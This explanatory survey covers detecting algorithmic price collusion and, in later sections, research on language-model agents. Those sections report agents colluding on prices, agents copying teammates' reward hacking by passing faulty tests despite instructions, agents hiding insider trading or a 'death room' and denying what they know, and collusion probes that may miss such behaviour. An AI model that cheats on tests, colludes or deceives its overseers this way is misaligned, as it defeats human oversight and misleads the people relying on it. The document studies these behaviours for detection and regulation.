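A firm could give an auditor a different policy from the one it uses, or its program could detect a test and behave differently, as Volkswagen's emissions software did. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes auditing the data an algorithm records while setting real prices. For each round, the record contains the price charged, the quantity sold, and the probability the algorithm assigned to each possible price.

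The audit estimates how much more the seller could have earned by consistently replacing some of its prices with others, while everyone else's prices stayed the same. This quantity is the seller's calibrated regret, also called swap regret:

regret = Σ_p max_q (1/T) Σ_t π_t(p) · [(q − c) · x_t(q) − (p − c) · x_t(p)]

Here T is the number of rounds, c is the cost of one unit, π_t(p) is the probability of charging p in round t, and x_t(p) is the quantity the seller would have sold at that price. For each price p, the formula uses the replacement q that would have raised profit the most. If a seller responds well to its market, its regret should approach zero as it learns.

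The record doesn't show what the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. The audit estimates those sales by giving more weight to sales at rarely charged prices. If the algorithm charges a price with a probability of 1 in 20, each sale at that price counts 20 times. The regulator also doesn't know the seller's exact cost, so it uses whichever cost in a plausible range gives the lowest regret. It then adds a margin of error, and the seller passes if the total is below a set limit.

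Sellers can pass the audit even if their prices move together. Hartline and colleagues give the example of hotels in a business district, which all know that demand is higher on weekdays. Each can charge more on those days without colluding. The audit allows this because it examines each price separately, in the rounds where the seller used it.

A simpler test would compare the seller's profit with what it could have earned from the best single price, but this can miss collusion. In one example, a seller can recognize customers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its competitor. No single price would have earned it more, so it passes the simpler test. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and the calibrated test detects this.

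Suppose we audit the demand-follower, the retaliator and the untested seller, and we know the profits at both prices. All three earned 10 per period when pricing Low would have brought 15, so each has a regret of 5 and fails. The test can identify both algorithms that make statistical mistakes and algorithms that learn collusive strategies, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes, but it can't distinguish between them.

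The retaliator's competitor also fails the audit, although pricing High is its best policy at a discount factor of 0.95. The audit holds the retaliator's prices fixed, so it leaves out the price war that a price cut would start. Hartline and colleagues accept this result because they consider it collusion when a seller keeps its price high to avoid a competitor's response. A regulator that wants to know why a seller prices high needs another method.

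### Missing data and unknown costs

The original audit requires a great deal of data, and sellers must give every price some chance of being chosen in every round. Suppose there are ten possible prices up to a maximum of 1, the seller gives each at least a 1% chance, the target for regret is 0.01 and the regulator wants 95% confidence. The formula then requires about 170 billion rounds to guarantee this accuracy. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the method suits busy online markets better than shops that change their prices once a day.

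*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) relaxes the first requirement. If the seller never charges a certain price, the audit assumes the highest sales that the data allow. For example, if a shop charges $2.99 but never $3.00, the audit assumes that it would have sold just as much at $3.00, which adds at most one cent per sale to its regret. But if a seller never charges a price as low as Low, the audit assumes that every customer would have bought at Low. The seller has to provide the evidence that it is competing, so a lack of data counts against it.

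Uncertainty about costs favors the seller. The researchers simulated two Q-learning sellers with unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At its true cost of 0.1, the first seller had an estimated regret of about 0.012, double the example limit of 0.006. If its cost had been 0.3, the same prices would have given a regret of only 0.003. A regulator that considers a cost of 0.3 plausible would let this seller pass, so the audit also requires an investigation of actual costs.

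The result also applies only to one period of operation. A seller that flips a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm passes the audit if the coin lands on the competitive one. Hartline and colleagues defend this by arguing that sales data can't show what the other algorithm would have done.

### When only market prices are visible

If a regulator can see only prices, it is hard to establish even that firms are reacting to one another. Their prices may move together because the firms respond to each other or because they face the same costs and demand. In 1993, the economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem, comparing it to watching a person and their mirror image. Someone who knew nothing about mirrors couldn't tell from the movements alone which was moving the other.

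Suppose two towns each have two petrol stations, and every station pays k cents per litre for fuel. In the first town, each station charges k + 4 and ignores the other. In the second, each charges 2 + k/2 plus half of the other's price. If both stations in the second town charge p, then p = 2 + k/2 + p/2, which gives p = k + 4. The prices are the same in both towns whatever the fuel costs, so an auditor cannot tell from records of prices and shared costs which stations are reacting to each other.

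An auditor can tell the two cases apart using a change that affects only one station. If one station's cost rises by a cent in the first town, that station raises its price by a cent and the other keeps its price the same. In the second town, the station with the higher cost raises its price by two-thirds of a cent and the other raises its price by one-third. The order in which the stations move is less reliable evidence, since a station may move first only because it learns about a cost change sooner.

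### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the spread of pricing software among German petrol stations affected competition. The software became widely available in 2017, and stations have had to report every price change in real time since 2013.

No public record shows which stations adopted the software. In a summary of the study, Clark and Ershov (2023) explain how their team inferred adoption. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

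Stations that adopted the software might have raised their margins anyway, for instance because they had better managers or because local conditions were changing. The researchers therefore predicted whether a station would adopt from the share of its brand's stations that had, because a brand's head office may help its stations pay for software for reasons unrelated to any one station. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. The estimate could be wrong if brands that promoted the software changed other things about their stations at the same time.

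Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with competitors. Better software could raise margins without weakening competition, for example by predicting demand more accurately, but that should also benefit stations with no local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. Clark and Ershov estimated that increase at almost 40%, compared with similar markets where no station had adopted it.

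Shared costs and demand are a poor explanation for these comparisons, since both also affect stations without competitors and markets where only some stations adopted the software. The comparisons are good evidence that the software changed how stations competed, but they don't show that it learned to threaten retaliation. Two learning algorithms can also drift to high prices together without threats, and this too would happen only where both sellers use them.

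The stations' responses provide some further evidence. In markets where every station had adopted, a station became more likely to cut its price immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. The researchers had used faster responses to identify adopters, which would explain some increase in quick responses, but not why only the response to price cuts changed. A quick cut makes undercutting less profitable, as a punishment would, but stations also cut prices quickly when they are competing for customers.

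In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied markets with two stations, using slightly different signs of adoption. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests that the algorithms needed time to learn. If the software only let stations react faster, we would expect margins to rise sooner.

The stations may also have had the same supplier, since Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If competing stations used the same program, their prices might have risen because the program coordinated them, rather than because separate algorithms adapted to each other. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software because they can't tell from their data which program each station used.

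### Rents and shared software

The dispute over rents in the United States also centers on shared software. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim (2026) studied apartment buildings whose managers set rents with common pricing software, including RealPage products. They associate the software with higher rents during economic recoveries, according to Eschenbaum and Meylahn.

This finding fits two explanations. The software may help a landlord notice rising demand and raise rents sooner, which an independent landlord would also want to do. Or it may help landlords raise rents together. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that buildings with the software cut rents more in downturns. Better forecasting would explain this, but it doesn't rule out coordination, since the software could help with both.

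### What the law requires beyond parallel prices

The main US competition law, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Hartline and colleagues explain that, under current if controversial readings of the law, firms are liable only if they made an agreement, not if they reached high prices merely by taking account of one another. To infer an agreement from parallel prices, courts look for "plus" evidence, which tends to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. In 1988, the judge Stephen Breyer gave a practical reason for requiring an agreement, which is that courts can't easily order a firm to set its prices without considering how its competitors are likely to react.

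Two retaliators that learned their policies separately would break no law. A failed regret audit wouldn't prove an agreement. It can show that a price was against the seller's immediate interest, which courts sometimes treat as plus evidence, but a seller facing a retaliator would charge that price without any agreement. Hartline and colleagues therefore propose a new rule requiring pricing algorithms to keep passing the audit.

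The government's case against RealPage instead depended on shared information. Hartline and colleagues describe the Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit, which alleged that landlords used the company's software to share confidential data and align their rents. In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to set rents but could still train its models on private data that was at least a year old. The company did not admit wrongdoing.

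Customers also sued hotel operators in Las Vegas over shared pricing software. In August 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of that case. The hotels had each licensed the same software, but it did not pool their confidential information, and the court found that the licenses did not restrain competition.

Two state laws passed in 2025 go further. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to pricing methods that two or more people use and that rely on competitors' data. It prohibits using or distributing such a method as part of an illegal agreement, or coercing anyone to adopt the prices it recommends. The law also makes cases easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action, only facts that make an agreement plausible. New York's S7882 restricts landlords' use of software that gathers data from several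 landlords and recommends rents.

US Senate bill S.232 would restrict pricing algorithms nationally. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (July 2026), Hartline, Wang and Zhang list the bill and criticize attempts to ban all exchange of information between algorithms. They prove that, in some games, a learner that makes full use of its own past results can't avoid generating valuable information.

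To illustrate the proof, they describe a learner with three actions. The first earns ½ per round in the first half of the game and loses 1 per round in the second half. The second loses 1 per round in the first half and earns 1 per round in the second. The third always earns 0. No single action earns more than 0 overall, but a learner with no calibrated regret earns at least ¼ per round on average because it can tell from past results when to switch. When two algorithms play each other, one's gradual learning can cause similar changes in payoffs, which the other can exploit.

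This is a good argument against banning every form of implicit communication, but a weaker one against laws that target shared data, because the learners in the proof see only their own results and never a competitor's private information. Hartline and colleagues themselves recommend closer scrutiny of shared software suppliers.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without reaching a full agreement. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves such coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation. Firms are still allowed to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are likely to do.

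A firm can be liable merely for using a shared system if it knows that the system is coordinating prices. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, the operator of a booking system for travel agencies messaged the agencies to announce a cap on discounts. The court held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in the coordination unless they distanced themselves from it. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, firms can't escape liability for illegal pricing by blaming an algorithm.

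Clark and Ershov describe how Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, considered in 2018 what legal changes to make if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew. It suggested that firms accused of an infringement might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it, and that the software's suppliers might also be liable.

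## Finding why language-model agents collude or copy misconduct

A firm can also leave its pricing to a large language model, which takes instructions in plain English and usually writes out its reasoning before it acts. Researchers can change the instructions, the written plans or the messages from other agents one at a time and see which change affects the agent's choice.

### Two sets of instructions

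Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of language models set prices in the simulated market from the Q-learning experiments, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, each model received its cost, a price ceiling, recent prices and its own recent profits, and its notes from the previous period. It then explained its reasoning, wrote new plans and insights, and set a price. The instructions were to seek the highest long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or retaliation. The models could communicate only through their prices.

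The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of GPT-4 for each. The profit prompt told the seller not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The volume prompt pointed out that pricing below the competitor typically sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit prompt led to higher ones, sometimes above the monopoly price. The average price with the volume prompt was 1.69. When the researchers asked whether a lower price would typically sell more, models with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20, so the sellers with the profit prompt weren't missing the information in the volume prompt.

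A seller's price also depended on its rival's prompt. A seller with the profit prompt charged less when its rival had the volume prompt than when both had the profit prompt. In the mixed pairs, the seller with the volume prompt earned more.

If fear of future punishment keeps prices high, sellers that care less about the future should charge less. Fish and colleagues tested this by adding to the volume prompt that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. But that wording doesn't specify how much better sooner is. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gave sellers a specific discount factor, which did affect prices. Two patient sellers settled about 22% above the competitive price, whereas impatient ones priced competitively. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11%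 with four and 3% with five. When a language model faced a Q-learning seller, the high prices did not last.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the profit prompt. Prices were still high, with an average of 1.79 and a median of 1.72.

### Rewriting a seller's plans

Fish and colleagues tested whether concern about price wars leads sellers to keep prices high. They returned to an early period in each run of the original experiment, replaced one seller's plans with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and had it choose its price again. In 3,024 such tests, the new prices were on average 0.039 higher than the original ones, which is about 4% of the markup a monopolist would charge. The researchers round this to 5%.

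Erasing the seller's insights is unlikely to explain the whole price increase by itself. In a second set of tests, the researchers used the same procedure with sentences about undercutting the competitor, and prices fell by 0.038. Since both sets erased the same insights, the difference of 0.077 between them must come from the content of the sentences.

A sentence expressing worry about price wars can therefore lead a seller to raise its price, but the sellers rarely wrote such sentences. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The inserted sentence also replaced the whole plan, so it probably had more influence than it would have had among other sentences.

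Fish and colleagues suggest that sellers with the profit prompt are wary of price wars even when they don't write about them. Their evidence is that the inserted sentence raised these sellers' prices by only 0.020, compared with 0.058 for sellers with the volume prompt. But the sellers with the profit prompt already charged more, so they may have had less room to raise their prices.

### What stated reasons can prove

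The experiment with rewritten plans shows that a plan can affect the next price, because the model receives the plan as input. It doesn't show that the models' explanations for their prices are accurate or complete. A language model's explanation can omit the factor that changed its answer, or cite one that made no difference.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared what nine language models wrote about their pricing with how they priced. For markets with two sellers, another language model listed the causal claims in each seller's reasoning, such as that the competitor's price affects its own. The researchers then tested statistically which variables in the market's records helped predict others. The most collusive model was open about its intention to cooperate but inaccurate about what its prices depended on.

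In markets with three sellers, GPT-5's reasoning matched the statistical pattern perfectly, but its prices were still above the competitive level. A regulator therefore can't treat accurate reasoning as a sign of competition. The perfect match is also less impressive than it sounds, because with three sellers the test checks only whether each seller mentions the rivals whose past prices help predict its own, and mentioning a rival in about 5 of the 300 rounds is enough to count.

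To learn whether a seller's rival would really start a price war, we have to test the rival.

### Forcing a price cut

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copy a market in the middle of a run and force one seller in the copy to cut its price. For example, if both sellers charge 1.81, the test might force one down to 1.63 for one period. The researchers then compare the other seller's next price in the copy with its price in the original market. Both versions use the same random numbers, so any difference should come from the cut. (Models that run on OpenAI's servers still vary somewhat, which adds noise.)

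Even without collusion, a seller will normally respond to a rival's price cut. Tran and Yu calculate that a seller interested only in its current profit would match 29% to 44% of the cut. Fish and colleagues found that if a rival's last price was lower by 1 unit, a seller with the profit prompt charged 0.103 less, and one with the volume prompt 0.022 less. They consider this consistent with reward and punishment, but the result is less convincing because the response is weaker than we would expect from ordinary competition. Each seller's price also depended on its own previous price, so the effect would build up if the rival's price stayed low. With the profit prompt, it would reach 0.103/(1 − 0.484) = 0.20, which is still below 0.29.

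Tran and Yu tested nine language models as sellers without training them or telling them to punish price cuts, and only one did so. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. Some reached high prices by following rules that ignored the market. When the researchers multiplied all costs and prices by ten, as if changing the currency, these agents' prices moved relative to the competitive and monopoly levels, which would not happen in any equilibrium.

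GPT-5.2 with the instructions from Fish and colleagues was the exception, matching a 10% cut almost exactly. However, only two of its eight sessions reached a cartel-like outcome, and the test could not establish whether the cut was profitable.

Tran and Yu also trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning against different rivals. The model learned to keep its price high and ignore price cuts when the rival always copied its last price, and to match cuts when the rival undercut it. When the researchers paired each trained model with a copy of itself, both pairs earned 96% of the possible gain from collusion. When the researchers forced a price cut, the model trained against the copying rival didn't respond, while the one trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut in full. In four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival, the response was strong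 enough to make a 10% cut unprofitable. Since the two models differed only in their training rival, that rival explains why only one retaliates.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents that work as a team can also learn misconduct from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design, main measure and predictions before collecting the data.

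The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Working alone, GPT-5.6-luna agents cheated 7% of the time.

In another experiment, teams of 4 or 16 agents shared a record of earlier submissions, each labeled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat by a teammate, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures don't prove that agents copied one another, because teammates worked on the same problem. Some problems may make any agent more likely to cheat, so cheats could cluster within teams even if no agent looked at the record.

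In other experiments, Vaid therefore wrote the record in advance, using code from a real cheater and changing one feature at a time. The agents in every condition worked on the same set of problems. Nothing about these agents could have influenced the record, so a difference between conditions too large to be chance must come from the feature that changed. The table gives the share of agents that cheated in the experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats.

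| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

We can apply the calculation used for o3's broken promises to the cheating rates with one cheat in the record. At least 90% of GPT-4.1's cheats then turn out to have depended on the teammate's cheat, but for GPT-5.6-luna the lower bound is only 54%.

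One sentence in the team instructions, rather than working in a team, led GPT-5.6-luna to cheat often even when the record contained no cheats. The sentence stated that code passing the visible tests would be labeled accepted. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in only 4 of 68.

### Approval, example or teammate?

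An accepted cheat gives an agent both an example of code that passes and a sign that cheating is acceptable. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the code but added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. Cheating fell from 96% to 68%, so approval matters, but many agents cheated without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

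The agents' own explanations suggest that they acted as they did because they thought the behavior was approved. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Vaid considers the experiments with labels stronger evidence than these explanations, since written reasoning can omit the real cause.

All 84 agents cheated when the record presented the cheat as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 did when it presented the same code as the agent's own earlier attempt. Most of this effect therefore comes from seeing an accepted cheat, regardless of who wrote it.

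Seeing an accepted cheat can still influence an agent on the next problem. Of the agents that had seen one, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first agent's record had been empty. The model's weights never changed, so the influence must have come through the text of the conversation, and little of it passed through the notes.

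A warning from an honest teammate in the team chat reduced cheating, but much less after the system had accepted the cheat. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when it was labeled "accepted".

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, unlabeled. One planted agent in each network always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Because most of the cheating neighbors were live agents working on the same problem, this comparison has the same weakness as the comparison between 94% and 4%. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, as we would expect if cheating spread. But seeing honest neighbors fail can also lead agents to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing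 six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. The problem also mattered a lot, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem.

The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), small models that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning led stronger models to cheat too. According to Vaid, an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in that study.

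### What a collusion probe's score means

A probe might show whether an agent is colluding even when its messages look innocent. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) simulated committees of four language-model agents that discussed a question and then voted. In half of the runs, two agents had secret instructions to steer the vote towards a particular option. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish the colluders' activations from those of honest agents, and combined the agents' scores in several ways to judge the whole committee. Their methods distinguished colluding committees from honest ones with an AUROC of 1.00 for each of the four language models they tested.

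AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates colluders from non-colluders. It is the probability that a randomly chosen colluder scores higher than a randomly chosen non-colluder, with ties counting half. Suppose two colluders score 5 and 3, and two non-colluders score 4 and 1. The colluder scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

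A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm, because an alarm needs a threshold. On tasks unlike the training data, Rose and colleagues' best method caught 38% of colluding groups when the threshold was set to flag 1% of honest ones. If 100 of 10,000 groups were colluding, the alarm would catch 38 of them and wrongly flag 99 honest groups.

### Agents that received the instruction and refused

In Rose and colleagues' committees, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction rather than the agent's decision to follow it. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and a note saying they had decided not to collude. These refusers then declined in a private conversation with the other instructed agents.

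Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe using Rose and colleagues' method, but it could not tell colluders from refusers: its AUROC was 0.46, about the same as guessing. They also rebuilt a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, but only 19% of agents with no special instruction.

They then trained their own probe, including refusers among the non-colluders, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00. But the refusers' prompts contained the extra note, so this probe could have relied on the prompt too. When the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages and passed the same public messages through the model again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. It fell less with two other language models (to 0.77 and 0.80) and on a code-review task (to 0.75).

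Some of the drop may instead have occurred because the probe's training data included no colluders' messages without the instruction. The researchers therefore trained another probe on agents that had all received the same prompt, which described the scheme and let them decide whether to join. Some joined and others refused, and because both groups had the same prompt, it couldn't help the probe tell them apart. On new scenarios, this decision probe distinguished joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.98. It also distinguished the original colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.93 when the instruction was present and 0.73 when it was not. The activations therefore contain some information about the decision itself. But even the best version of this probe caught only 45% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

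The table below combines the main results with Mohsin and Rahman's list of what each comparison can show. "Own probe" means the probe trained with refusers.

| Comparison | What a high AUROC may reflect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and honest agents | The instruction, the goal or the decision | 1.00 for whole committees in Rose and colleagues |
| Colluders and refusers, full prompt | The refusal note, the goal or the decision | Published method 0.46, own probe 1.00, decision probe 0.93 |
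| Colluders and refusers, instruction and private messages removed | Only what the agents wrote | Own probe 0.61, decision probe 0.73 |
| Colluders that acted on the instruction and colluders that did not | The decision | Own probe 0.78 |
| Agents with a free choice, joiners and refusers | The decision | Own probe 0.86, decision probe 0.98 |
| Agents with a collusive goal trained into their weights and agents trained on honest replies | The goal, the decision or another trace of the training | Own probe 0.995, decision probe 0.93 |
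| Any groups, after the vote | The result of the vote | 0.990 for a rule that looks only at votes |

The last row matters because Rose and colleagues scored their committees after the vote. A rule that flags any vote for the colluders' option works almost perfectly at that point but detects nothing earlier. Mohsin and Rahman's own tests therefore use scores from before the vote.

Even the comparisons that isolate the decision are observational, unlike Vaid's experiment with planted records. The agents made their own choices, so something else about a scenario could have affected both the choice and the activations.

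Mohsin and Rahman gave some agents a collusive goal by training them on replies from colluders, and no prompt mentioned collusion. Their probe still picked out these agents, so it can't be responding only to the text of an instruction. They suggest that the probe mostly detects a collusive goal that the agent holds and has not refused. But at the alarm threshold from the earlier tests, it also flagged 21% of groups trained on honest replies and 28% of groups with no extra training.

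The researchers erased the probe's direction from the colluders' activations to test whether the models use what the probe detects. Collusion then succeeded in 26% of attempts instead of 41%, while erasing a random direction did not reduce it. Adding the probe's direction to the refusers' activations didn't make them collude. The information therefore contributes to collusion in this model but isn't enough to cause it.

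### Collusion without an instruction

All these probes were trained on agents that had been told to collude or given a description of a scheme to join. Rose and colleagues also tested theirs on pairs of agents that had received neither. Each agent had to accept or reject the other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough information to check it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent accepted the work anyway, which the researchers counted as collusion. Three of their five methods detected this no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. These results are hard to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, some of the agents may just have judged the work badly.

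Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on recordings from the study that introduced this task. The probe scored 0.50, while a simple classifier based on the words in the messages scored 0.89, because the agents discussed the collusion openly.

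## Deciding whether a message was meant to mislead

A false message may be a lie, a mistake or a habit. Only a liar sends it to affect what the hearer believes. Calling a message deceptive is therefore a claim that the sender's reason depended on another agent, the hearer, and the wording of the message can't settle whether that claim is true.

### Belief, falsehood and intention

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues gave a formal definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), using causal diagrams of games like those described earlier. A speaker deceives a hearer if

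- the speaker intentionally causes the hearer to believe something,
- that belief is false, and
- the speaker does not believe it.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) gives much the same definition, and Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) add in *Four Bridges* that the attempt has to succeed. The AI system that tried to hide its capabilities from a human who could see them therefore attempted to deceive but failed.

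Intention is the hardest part to test. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes asking what the agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay regardless, so he intended to get the payment. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed regardless, so he didn't intend to destroy it. By the same reasoning, a writer who simplifies a subject, knowing that some readers will misunderstand, doesn't intend the misunderstanding.

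Formally, an agent with policy π intends a set of outcomes Y if some alternative policy π̂ satisfies

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set would do. The left side is the payoff the agent expects from what it does. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if Y still came about. Requiring the smallest set keeps out side effects such as Alice's car. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome.

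### Three sellers of a faulty part

Suppose a seller can send a buyer the message "this part is sound" or stay silent. The message costs the seller 1 and a sale brings in 10. The buyer gains 5 from a sound part and loses 15 on a faulty one. Nine in ten parts offered with the message are sound, compared with half of the others. The buyer expects 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15 = 3 from buying after the message and 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 15 = −5 from buying without it, so the buyer buys only after the message.

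Three sellers each have a faulty part and send the message. The liar knows about the fault. The mistaken seller believes the part is sound because of an incorrect test report. The repeater is a program that learned to attach the message to every listing because, during training, buyers bought when it did.

To apply the test, we let a careless inspector convince the buyer in advance that the part is sound, and we tell the seller that this has happened. The seller now earns 10 by staying silent and 9 by sending the message. The liar and the mistaken seller both stay silent, which shows that they had sent the message to convince the buyer. The repeater sends it anyway and earns 1 less than by staying silent.

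| Seller | Buyer undecided | Buyer already convinced | Would fit the part in its own machine | Meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | Message | Silence | No | Yes |
| Mistaken seller | Message | Silence | Yes | No |
| Repeater | Message | Message | Depends on what else it learned | No |

The intention test can't distinguish the first two sellers, because both wanted the buyer to believe that the part was sound. They differ in their own beliefs about the part, which we can find out by giving them a decision where acting on a false belief would leave them worse off.

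A liar with a second reason can also look like the repeater. Suppose the message also moves the listing up on a website, which is worth 2 to the seller. If the buyer is already convinced, sending the message earns 10 − 1 + 2 = 11 and silence earns 10, so the liar keeps sending it. We therefore have to guarantee both the buyer's belief and the better position. Silence then earns 12, and the liar stops sending the message. Ward and colleagues' definition allows for this by letting Y contain several outcomes. Their example is a woman who gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, and who would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits.

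The seller also has to know that the buyer is already convinced. If we change what the hearer knows without telling the speaker, even a liar will act as before.

### Changing what the hearer knows

Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4 in short conversations. When they told it to make the user say "banana", it dropped hints about a yellow fruit and stopped once the user said the word. It kept hinting if the user said "apple", so it did not intend for the user to name just any fruit.

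Another trial shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have revealed to GPT-4 what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence changed GPT-4's own beliefs or priorities, when it was supposed to change only what the user knew.

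Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, varied what the hearer knew in a simulated trading firm. A language model plays a trader that has bought shares after a secret tip about a merger. Its manager, Amy, asks whether it received non-public information. In one version Amy knows only what the trader reports, and in the other she has already seen the tip. Shkolnikov measured how much probability the model assigned to the concealing answer relative to the truthful one before it chose either.

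This preference for concealment was higher when Amy didn't know than when she did, by 33 percentage points for Gemma 4 26B and 13 points for Qwen 3.6 27B. The report had no effect on the firm's profits in these trials, so the difference doesn't depend on a financial reward. But it does depend heavily on the question. The differences were 59 and 25 points when "no" was the concealing answer, but only 8 and 1 when "yes" was. The sentence stating that Amy knew also restated the fact that the model was supposed to admit, which might have prompted a truthful answer by itself. A follow-up experiment on the wording of Amy's belief was inconclusive.

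### A game with one informed player

Casey and colleagues studied hearers that could reply. In their game, four language-model agents choose among four rooms. Three contain food, which is worth 2 to an agent alone in the room, 1 each to two agents, and nothing to three or more. The fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses 1. One agent knows which room that is, and the others don't know that anyone has been told. Eight models each played the informed agent in 49 games.

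Under Casey and colleagues' broad definition of deception, which includes leaving the others uninformed, the informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of games, with rates from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for three other models. It made a false statement about a room or its own knowledge in only one of the 392 games, and in three more it offered to take the death room and then went elsewhere. In almost all the other deceptive games, it either proposed the death room to someone or kept quiet. Proposing a room implies that it is safe, so it can meet the 2023 definition without any false statement. Silence is harder to classify because it didn't lead the others to believe anything in particular about the room.

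In a second version, all the agents learned that one of them knew the death room, but not which one. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. It stayed high for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. False statements became more common, occurring in 42 games. In 39 of these, the informed agent denied having the information.

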